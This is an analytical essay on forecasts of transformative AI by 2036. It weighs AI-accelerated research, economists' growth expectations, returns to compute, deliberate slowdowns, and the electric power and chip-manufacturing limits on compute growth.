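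Nobody has yet measured which of these is most accurate. Trammell suggests giving teams of AI agents of different sizes the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. He also expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their results immediately. But copies of the same AI have the same biases, so a large group of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller group of people.

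Trammell's argument weakens the case for a runaway acceleration, but it does not make forecasts more sensitive to a stall. If coordination limits research, extra chips would add less to it, so going without them would slow research less. A stall slows research most if developers have more good ideas than they have compute to test. In the AI Futures Model's slower simulations, progress between automated AI research and superintelligence tapers off until compute grows further, so a stall during that period could delay superintelligence by years.

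### Measured speed-ups inside developers

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives the most direct evidence on whether this feedback has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included AI from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its AI's abilities, or its AI is less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' AI.

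METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and had access to internal data, but they cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

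The result is hard to reproduce with Kwa's midpoints. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In his model, AI would do about 60 percent of research tasks by the end of 2026 but make research only about 20 percent faster. If the 1.9 estimate is right, either labour matters more than he assumed or AI also helps in ways he left out, such as by improving the choice of experiments. In both cases, research would depend less on compute growth than his model implies. But under the lower estimate of 1.4, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which is not far from the model's figure.

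Anthropic may also have recognised the change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that by mid-July Anthropic's AI had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from it was low.

In an interview published in late November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help with all these tasks without making progress faster than the earlier trend, for instance if it only offset the growing difficulty of the work. METR's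 assessment of Anthropic is better evidence about speed because it compares measured progress over time. If AI has sped up research less at other developers than at Anthropic, their progress depends more on compute, and a stall in compute growth would delay them by more years than the models with a strong feedback loop suggest.

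## Other ways a forecast can fall below ten percent

Premise 3 is that only a stall in compute would bring every forecast of transformative AI by 2036 below ten percent. It is false if anything else could lower all three families of forecasts that far while frontier compute kept growing. The main possibilities are a stricter definition of the outcome, weaker returns to compute, a harder target for AI to reach, a method that leaves out recent progress, and a deliberate slowdown.

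### Explosive growth as the outcome

Someone who defines transformative AI by its economic effects can expect AI research to be automated early and still think transformative AI is unlikely by 2036. The 30 percent growth in Epoch AI's definition, for example, could come years after AI research is automated.

To keep the probability below ten percent, the delay before explosive growth would have to last roughly six to ten years. In the central example for computing requirements, with compute growing fourfold a year, the probability that a training run has met the requirement reaches ten percent in early 2031. If explosive growth always came at least six years after a training run met the requirement, its probability by the end of 2036 would stay below ten percent. If the threshold is instead a time horizon equal to a 40-year career, the delay would have to be about seven years at the old doubling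 time and eight and a half at the current one. Under Lifland's December 2025 forecast, it would have to be nine and a half years, because he gave a ten percent chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027.

Economists expect even longer delays. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of US growth from economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants also forecast growth in a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

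| Group | Median growth forecast for 2045–49 | Median in the rapid scenario | 10th to 90th percentile in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% a year | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

These are five-year averages, but one year of 30 percent growth and four of 2.5 percent would still average about 7.5 percent, above the economists' 90th percentile for the late 2040s even in the rapid scenario. The typical economist in the study would presumably give explosive growth by 2036 a probability of a few percent at most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that a separate panel expected rapid progress to double growth in advanced economies, which is also far short of 30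 percent.

The economists' most common reason for forecasting low growth was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise measured productivity. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, some also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others cited ageing populations, trade wars, and limits on energy, chips and data centre construction. These forecasts may therefore depend partly on the same limits that could cause a stall.

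Growth theory allows much faster change. Karger and colleagues cite models in which growth keeps accelerating once AI automates both production and research, and an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu of roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would advance. Better evidence about AI research would therefore leave much of this dispute unresolved.

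Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by about 2030. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, reached a 40-hour work week. If its 80 percent horizon is a quarter as long, it is already about ten hours. This does not show that the growth forecasts are too low, because the economists' main doubt is about adoption.

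The same panel gave much higher probabilities when asked about AI's overall importance. Experts gave a 24 percent chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35 percent chance of something close to Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI. The probability by 2036 would be below ten percent only if more than 70 percent of that 35 percent fell in 2037–40.

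The panel's forecast for AGI is also slightly above the threshold. The panel defined AGI as a commercial AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, a 25 percent chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives 20 percent by 2039, or about 15 percent by the end of 2036 if the probability builds up evenly.

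### The case for multi-decade timelines

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) is one of the most detailed arguments for a long wait. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median forecast of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. He estimated that people doing such work earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when AI revenue would reach that amount. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent exponential rate, it would get there in seven or eight years.

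Erdil expected growth to slow well before then, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubled. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, reaching the target takes seven years at a constant growth rate but 26 years with Erdil's slowdown. His precedent was the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year on average in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom boom ended.

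Erdil argued for long timelines but still gave a 30 percent chance of full remote-work automation by April 2035, three times the ten percent threshold. The slowdown has not yet reached every company. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, although the project expected this growth to slow soon.

Physical work could delay explosive growth further. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, said on its podcast that they expected AI to be able to do all mental tasks by about 2034 or 2035. Sevilla thought this could raise economic growth to about 10 percent a year, but not to 30 percent without robots, because people could do only about a third of US work entirely remotely, or about 30 percent of working time. Edelman was less sure that the need for robots would cause a long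 delay, because AI could use a phone camera to guide untrained people through skilled manual work, and many experiments run in parallel could quickly make robots cheaper.

A forecaster who defines transformative AI as explosive growth can therefore put its probability below ten percent without expecting a stall. Premise 3 is false under that definition. The delay does not affect a forecast of automated AI research, and it matters little on Muehlhauser's reading, in which developments that guarantee an industrial revolution count even before most of their effects arrive.

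### Weaker returns to compute

Compute could also keep growing while each increase brings less progress. Developers might run short of useful training data, or scaling up reinforcement learning might stop improving AI.

The progress gained from additional effective compute would have to fall sharply and soon to bring the forecast below ten percent. In the central example for computing requirements, each order of magnitude of effective compute would have to bring only about 42 percent as much progress as it does now, starting in 2027. If the distribution of requirements is half as wide, a fall to 59 percent would be enough.

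With a 40-year career as the central guess for the time-horizon threshold, the forecast would fall below ten percent only if the doubling time rose immediately from 3.6 months to about 24 months and stayed there for ten years. The doubling time would have to rise to about one year for a threshold of 40 times a career, and to nearly six years for a threshold of one work year. A slowdown that began in 2029 would be too late for the 40-year threshold, because at the current pace that forecast passes ten percent in mid-2028.

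Forecasts from models in which AI speeds up AI research are harder to lower this way. The AI Futures Model assumes that training data improve in proportion to algorithms. When Lifland allowed for a data shortage and for mistakes in the model, his median date for an Automated Coder moved only to mid-2032, which still left more than a 50 percent chance of one by 2036. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that his 90th percentile also moved, from 2062 to 2085.

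Kokotajlo named two possible weaknesses of current methods. They may not let AI keep learning after training, and AI may need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. He said he would not be surprised if developers had covered only a small part of the distance to human ability in either. But he thought it plausible that they were only a few years from closing both gaps, and noted that deep learning had overcome many supposed limits in the previous decade.

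Erdil gave a different reason to expect weaker returns. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that they were only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the agent tasks of early 2025. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that the human brain does well. AI would then need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. If he is right, a stall in compute growth is more worrying, because widespread automation would require an enormous stock of chips.

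The measurements from 2026 do not yet show weaker returns. Time horizons grew faster than before, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to Anthropic's progress over the following year. A shortage of data could still appear, particularly in fields where a program can't check the answers.

### A harder target in the same model

A forecaster can also keep a model's structure but make its target harder to reach. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter sets how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes relative to the previous doubling. If this parameter is 1, horizons grow exponentially with effective compute. The project's forecasters set it below 1, so each doubling takes less effective compute than the last.

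The AI Futures Project models AI's horizon with a faster-than-exponential curve. Its reason is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, which an exponential curve never does. A reader of the project's blog objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system and would have a finite horizon, however long. The project agreed that exponential trends are generally more common, but kept the faster curve for AI's horizon.

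A computational physicist who writes as titotal had criticised an earlier form of this assumption, in the model behind *AI 2027*. There the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the last, so even an infinite number of doublings would take a limited time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. The choice of target matters much less than it would on an exponential curve. Ten work years is 120 times as long as one work month, but a horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches one work month after about 28 months and ten work years after about 37. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take about 42 and 73 months to reach the same targets.

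Titotal argued that neither theory nor data justified the curve in the AI 2027 timelines model. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepted some corrections but denied that they made the model bad. The main correction would have moved the median date by about nine months.

The December 2025 version is also sensitive to this assumption. When a user of the model's website set the parameter to 1, the model predicted the Automated Coder in 2042. One of the project's members got 2035 with different values for the other parameters, and Kwa had found that changing the parameter could push the date as late as 2049.

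A median of 2042 still implies a probability well above ten percent by the end of 2036. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th percentile for the arrival of an Automated Coder was a year and a half away, and his median was six and a half years away. If the time until arrival has a lognormal distribution with the same relative spread, a median of mid-2042 implies about a 36 percent chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2036, and a median of mid-2049 implies about 25 percent.

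The late dates have also become harder to defend. Growth in time horizons has sped up since titotal's critique, although more compute or AI's own research could explain this even if each doubling isn't getting easier. The AI Futures Project also found in August 2026 that forecasts based on horizons, revenue and coding uplift gave similar dates. Its members chose the inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. Kokotajlo's simple uplift calculation gives a date after 2036 only if uplift minus one takes more than about 29 months to double. He estimated five months, and surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested even faster growth.

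In the other families, the forecast falls below ten percent only if the target is extreme. If compute grows fourfold a year, the central computing requirement would have to be about 10⁴³ FLOP, well above the top of the range that Epoch AI drew from Cotra's work. If time horizons double every seven months, the central threshold would have to be about 6,000 careers.

### A method that leaves out recent progress

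Davidson's semi-informative priors, which gave about 8 percent for AGI by 2036, need none of these changes to produce a low figure. As Epoch AI explains, the method multiplies together the chances of no AGI in each successive year:

P(AGI by 2036) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that AGI arrives in the first year of the forecast, and each later p is the probability for its year if AGI has not yet arrived. The method lowers the yearly probability after each year without AGI, using a version of Laplace's rule, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. If the total probability for 2021–36 is 8 percent and each year counts as one trial, the first year has about a 0.54 percent chance. After six years without AGI, the chance for the remaining ten years is about 5 percent.

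Some versions of the method account for compute. If each one percent increase in compute counts as a trial, fivefold annual growth provides about 160 trials a year and a stall provides about 34. A stall would then lower the forecast, though Davidson's overall central estimate is already below ten percent.

The larger problem is that the method leaves out evidence of progress. Since 2021, AI's time horizon on software tasks has grown from minutes or less to a work week, and AI has begun to speed up its developers' research. This evidence seems at least twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, and a ratio of about two is enough to raise a 5 percent probability to ten percent.

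A low prior also doesn't change what the other models forecast. Someone who averages Davidson's method, which gives 5 percent, with a model that gives 60 percent would have to put more than 90 percent of the weight on Davidson's to get below 10 percent. They would need a separate argument for disregarding the other models almost entirely.

### A deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts exclude this possibility, but it was unclear whether its earlier forecasts did. An effective pause would make transformative AI less likely to arrive, even if the published forecasts were right about what was feasible.

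The AI Futures Project itself now recommends slowing down. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it calls Plan A, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but can't prevent it. Delaying superintelligence would not necessarily delay transformative AI, because Plan A pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and AI that good could already do the scientific work in Karnofsky's definition.

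*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a stricter agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI's abilities while letting people use current, safe applications. If governments adopted such an agreement before AI became transformative and enforced it through 2036, it could bring all three families below ten percent.

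Whether a policy counts against premise 3 depends on what it restricts. A limit on the total supply of AI chips would cause a stall, so it is one way premise 3 could be true. A ban on developing more capable AI, with chip production still growing to serve existing products, would be a counterexample. A limit on the size of training runs is an intermediate case, because it would directly lower forecasts based on the largest run, but developers could use their remaining chips for experiments and keep improving algorithms.

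The pause would also have to start early. A pause beginning in 2031 would be just in time to keep the central computing-requirement example below ten percent, but too late for the 40-year-career threshold or Lifland's forecast of an Automated Coder, which both pass ten percent between 2027 and 2029.

Someone's overall probability also depends on how likely they think a pause is. If h is the probability of transformative AI without a pause, and an effective pause rules it out, the chance of a pause must be more than 1 − 0.10/h to bring the total below ten percent. Even if h is only 20 percent, the chance of a pause must be more than 50 percent. Plan A estimates only a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Even if that chance were 20 percent and the plan prevented transformative AI altogether, a forecast of 60 percent would fall only to 48 percent.

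### Routes that work alone and in combination

Several smaller changes can combine to lower a forecast. In the central computing-requirement example, suppose returns to compute fall by a quarter from 2027, the requirement is ten times higher, and explosive growth begins a little over three years after AI meets the requirement. Together, these changes lower the probability of explosive growth by 2036 to about ten percent, even with compute still growing fourfold a year. None of them would be enough alone.

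In the table, "alone" means that the route could bring a forecast below ten percent without a stall or any of the other routes. The time-horizon column uses a 40-year career as the central threshold.

| Route | Computing requirement | Time horizons | AI speeding up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth as the outcome | Alone, if growth follows about 6 years later | Alone, with a delay of 7 to 8.5 years | Alone, with a delay of about 9.5 years on Lifland's dates |
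| Weaker returns to compute | Alone, if returns fall by nearly 60% from 2027 | Alone, if the doubling time rises at once to about 24 months | Only in combination, on the adjustments forecasters have made |
| Harder target | Alone only at about 10⁴³ FLOP | Alone only at about 6,000 careers | Only in combination; a median of 2042 still gives about 36% |
| Semi-informative priors | No effect on the model; must almost replace it | No effect on the model; must almost replace it | No effect on the model; must almost replace it |
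| Enforced ban on more capable AI | Alone, if it starts by early 2031 | Alone, if it starts by mid-2028 at the current pace | Alone, if it starts by mid-2027 on Lifland's dates |
| Legal limit on the supply of chips | Counts as a stall | Counts as a stall | Counts as a stall |

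## Electric power as a limit

Premise 4 is that a limit on electric power, chips or capital could cause a stall. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips did. A power shortage would affect every use of AI chips, including training, experiments and serving customers.

### From chips to gigawatts

The power that AI chips need is

power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead

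An Nvidia H100 chip has a rated power of 700 watts, but a data centre needs about 1,700 watts to run one, including the power for servers, networking and cooling. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s, which would need about 27 megawatts at that rate.

Epoch AI used that run to estimate how much power a 2030 run would need if it used 5,000 times as much computing, or 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It expected chips to do about four times as much work per watt by then. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and spreading the computing over three times as long would cut the power needed to a third. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW), enough to supply around 6 million US homes.

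After 2030, most further power savings would have to come from better chips, because developers can't keep making runs longer or numbers less precise. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40 percent a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26 percent, according to Epoch AI. The table extends the 6 GW example by six years at each rate.

| Compute growth per year after 2030 | Power for the run in 2036, efficiency up 40% a year | Power for the run in 2036, efficiency up 26% a year |
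|---|---|---|
| 4 times | about 3,300 GW | about 6,100 GW |
| 2 times | about 51 GW | about 96 GW |
| 1.4 times (a stall) | 6 GW | about 11 GW |

All US power plants have a capacity of about 1,200 GW, so the largest training run could not keep growing fourfold a year until 2036 without a far bigger improvement in chips. If it doubled every year instead, it would need 51 to 96 GW, which would be very hard but not obviously impossible.

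Compute growth of 1.4 times a year needs little or no extra power, because a developer could get it by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. A power shortage could cause a stall by itself only if the power available to AI grew by no more than about 11 percent a year.

### Forecasts for 2030 and the capacity in place

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast started from the supply of power. It estimated that the best-supplied developer could use 2 to 45 GW for one training run spread across the US in 2030, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. In the central case, US data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 GW, and uses other than AI would take 60 GW of the total, leaving 30 GW for AI. One company might have a third of that 30 GW and put 80 percent of its share, about 8 GW, into a single run.

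*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, a US electricity research institute, estimated demand instead. It projected that the largest training run would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, assuming growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, but did not model whether anyone could supply that much power.

The capacity already in place suggests that the 2024 supply estimate was too low. According to Epoch AI, running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that data centre power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. If that continued, the total would be near 60 GW by the end of 2026, although some of the chips would not yet be installed. If half of the chips are in the US, the country now has about as much AI capacity as the 2024 forecast expected in 2030.

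No single site is close to the 2030 range yet. The largest that Epoch AI tracked in May 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at 1.1 GW, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would pass 4 GW around the end of 2027 and 16 GW in 2029. Announced plans are a weaker guide than this trend. OpenAI's Stargate project aims for more than 9 GW by 2029 but had only 0.3 GW running in April 2026.

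The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects slower growth. Its central projection, published in April 2026 in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, is that data centres of all kinds will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres triples over those five years, which means growing by a factor of about 1.25 a year, compared with 1.5 in 2025. If chips become 26 to 40 percent more efficient each year, computing power could grow by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. This implies that growth in the world's AI compute would slow severely before 2030.

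The IEA also thinks that bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the next few years, but that investment in removing them could allow more growth after 2030. If so, power would be scarcest before the stall is supposed to happen. Evans (2026) reports for Carbon Brief that the agency's latest World Energy Outlook, published in November, kept its main scenarios much the same despite the energy shock from the Hormuz crisis.

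US data centres used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, according to a national laboratory's estimate cited in CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Our World in Data puts their current share at about 5 percent, and Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF projects about 12 percent in 2030. Forecasters in Texas expect the state's yearly electricity demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

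Such forecasts have been badly wrong before. Lovins (2025) recalls that the US coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020.

### Lead times for connections and equipment

The US has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). The lead times below come from Epoch AI's 2024 study, the trade publication Utility Dive and *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the IEA's April report.

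| What a developer or utility needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| New transmission line | about 10 years |
| Grid connection for a new US power plant | about 5 years in the queue, as of 2024 |
| Large gas turbine | 4 to 5 years |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Construction of a gas or solar plant | under 2 years |

Some of these waits overlap, but a plant that takes two years to build can't generate power for five if its turbine takes that long to arrive. The wait for transformers has grown since 2024, when it was up to two years.

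Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. Jaffe (2026) reported in August that GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW, Siemens Energy 69 GW and Mitsubishi 35 GW. GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 and expected to have contracted more than half of that year's deliveries by the end of 2026. About 80 percent of its customers were utilities and other traditional buyers, and the rest were data centres.

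GE Vernova plans to raise its output from 20 GW a year to 30 GW by 2030, though one bank analyst told investors it was too early to judge the plan. A Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global that the market is limited by supply rather than demand. Even so, *The IEA Weighs in* predicts that manufacturers will expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones, because they would be left with idle factories if the AI boom ended.

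New nuclear plants are unlikely to help much by the early 2030s. In 2024 the US had no full-scale plant under construction. Data centre operators have signed conditional agreements with developers of small modular reactors, which are meant to be quicker to build. These agreements grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*.

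Permits have no standard lead time. The IEA reports that the surge in applications for data centres is straining planning and regulatory systems, which also have to approve the power plants, power lines and pipelines that serve the data centres.

### Ways round the bottlenecks

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, though few projects have moved so quickly. Developers have proposed about 70 GW of on-site capacity, almost all of it in the US, but only 5.6 GW was under construction when the IEA reported in April. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030.

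An on-site plant also needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre's demand, according to the IEA, because it has no grid for backup. AI data centres are hard to supply in any case because their demand can change by more than half of their capacity within a second. Batteries can smooth these swings, but they don't shorten the wait for a turbine.

Flexible demand could free up more power without new plants. Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so they have spare capacity at most other times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that US grids could supply another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, but adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Developers would also have to leave expensive chips idle for a few hours, but that is a small loss if it connects them to the grid years earlier.

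Developers can get around the power limits of a single site by spreading a training run over several. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, and a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. In October 2025, Epoch AI described how a developer could carry out a 10 GW run across a dozen sites.

The sites would have to exchange updates to the model throughout training. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds on an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop, which would allow about 240 million updates in 300 days. It estimated that the connections available in 2030 would support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Spreading training across sites makes local power limits less important but does not increase the total supply of power.

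Developers could also build abroad. After touring China's AI industry, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China told Fortune (2025) that people there considered power for data centres a "solved problem", though she said she was not an energy expert. China's constraint seems to be chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

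The Gulf states are another option for US developers, but war has made them riskier. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long Hormuz crisis probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The IEA notes that data centres have become targets in conflict zones.

### Public resistance

Much of the opposition to data centres in the US concerns power bills. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76 percent higher than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres. Some industry observers instead blame the regional grid operator's forecasts. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

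A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, however, found that average retail prices tended to be lower in states where demand grew, because more customers shared the cost of the grid. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an especially large share of the power. This pattern may not last if utilities have to build expensive new plants and lines.

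People living near data centres also object to pollution. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus 1 after the company installed gas turbines.

Seven companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, have signed a White House pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades their AI projects need, according to OraCore's *AI’s real bottleneck is power, not chips*. The pledge is weaker than a law, but it could reduce opposition if households stop blaming data centres for higher bills. Opponents have also turned to moratoria on new data centres, and lawsuits now claim that the moratoria are unconstitutional.

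An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies wrote in July 2026 that community opposition and labour shortages cast doubt on the boom in power investment. The bank still expected data centres to come online faster in the coming years, "but not without hiccups". A local moratorium mostly sends a project elsewhere. Restrictions would cause a stall only if they covered most of the places with spare power and stayed in force for years.

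### A hard limit or a cost

Ostrovsky thinks the US will probably produce enough power, because developers who can pay for chips can also pay for electricity. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that an H100 cost about $30,000, that building a gas plant to power it would add $1,500 to $4,000, and that running the plant would add about $2,000. Power would therefore raise the cost of the hardware by at most about 20 percent.

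That share would grow over time. Epoch AI assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every two years and computing power per watt every three. After six years, a dollar would buy eight times as much computing, which would need twice as much power. Power would therefore cost 40 percent as much as chips in 2030 and, by the same arithmetic, 80 percent in 2036. If chips kept becoming 40 percent more efficient each year, the share would hardly rise.

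Turbines have become expensive, but they still cost much less than the chips they power. Utility Dive reports one analyst's estimate of $1,800 per kilowatt for aeroderivative turbines, a type based on jet engines. With 70 percent extra capacity, that is about $3,100 for each kilowatt of demand, compared with about $17,000 for a kilowatt's worth of H100s.

Those who see power as a hard limit mostly worry about how quickly it can be added. The think tank IFP questioned whether the US could build computing infrastructure fast enough to stay at the frontier, and Goldman Sachs has warned that a power shortage could severely limit the industry's growth. Turbine factories are already full, so a developer that offers more for a turbine in 2027 mostly takes it from another buyer. For the same reason, the IEA doubts that on-site generation would get power to the industry as a whole any faster.

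Developers can do little to increase the supply of turbines and transformers before about 2029. By the early 2030s, they could have paid for new factories, if manufacturers believed that demand would last. Power is therefore most likely to limit growth after 2030 if manufacturers stay cautious now, or if they expand and buyers then cancel their orders. Buyers would cancel because they had lost confidence in AI, so developers would need less power anyway.

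### Whether power alone could cause a stall

*Scaling Intelligence* described more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030 as plausible. The table starts from 100 GW at the end of 2030 and shows how fast computing power could grow if the world added the same amount of power for AI each year.

| Power added each year, 2031–36 | Capacity at end of 2036 | Compute growth per year, efficiency up 26% | Compute growth per year, efficiency up 40% |
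|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 GW | 1.26 times | 1.40 times |
| 15 GW | 190 GW | 1.40 times | 1.56 times |
| 25 GW | 250 GW | 1.47 times | 1.63 times |
| 50 GW | 400 GW | 1.59 times | 1.76 times |
| 100 GW | 700 GW | 1.74 times | 1.94 times |

Adding 15 GW a year would roughly match the pace of 2025 and be close to the average needed to go from 30 GW to 100 GW by 2030. At that pace, compute would stall only if chip efficiency improved at the slower rate. If efficiency improved at the faster rate, compute would stall only if the world stopped adding power for AI altogether.

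Additions will probably exceed 15 GW. The US alone added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010, and turbine makers are expanding. But AI would have to share the new supply with every other user, and even 100 GW a year would not let computing power double annually.

A larger starting capacity would make growth harder to sustain. AI might have 200 GW in 2030 if Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW for the US proved right. Adding 25 GW a year would then allow growth of only 1.4 to 1.5 times. But reaching 200 GW would require adding about 34 GW a year from the end of 2025, so annual additions would have to fall after 2030 for growth to be this slow.

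Power alone is therefore unlikely to limit growth in the world's AI compute to 1.4 times a year through 2036. It is much more likely to limit it to between 1.5 and 1.8 times a year, which would multiply compute by 11 to 34 over six years, compared with 7.5 in a stall. A leading developer could grow faster by taking a larger share of the world's power. Doubling its share over those six years would raise its yearly growth by 12 percent, for example from 1.6 to about 1.8 times.

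## Chip manufacturing as a limit

Extra power is useful only if manufacturers can make enough chips to run on it. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in March 2026 that chips were again becoming a tighter limit than power. A data centre can be built in less than a year, but a chip factory takes two to three years.

### From lithography machine to finished chip

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto each wafer, one layer at a time. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

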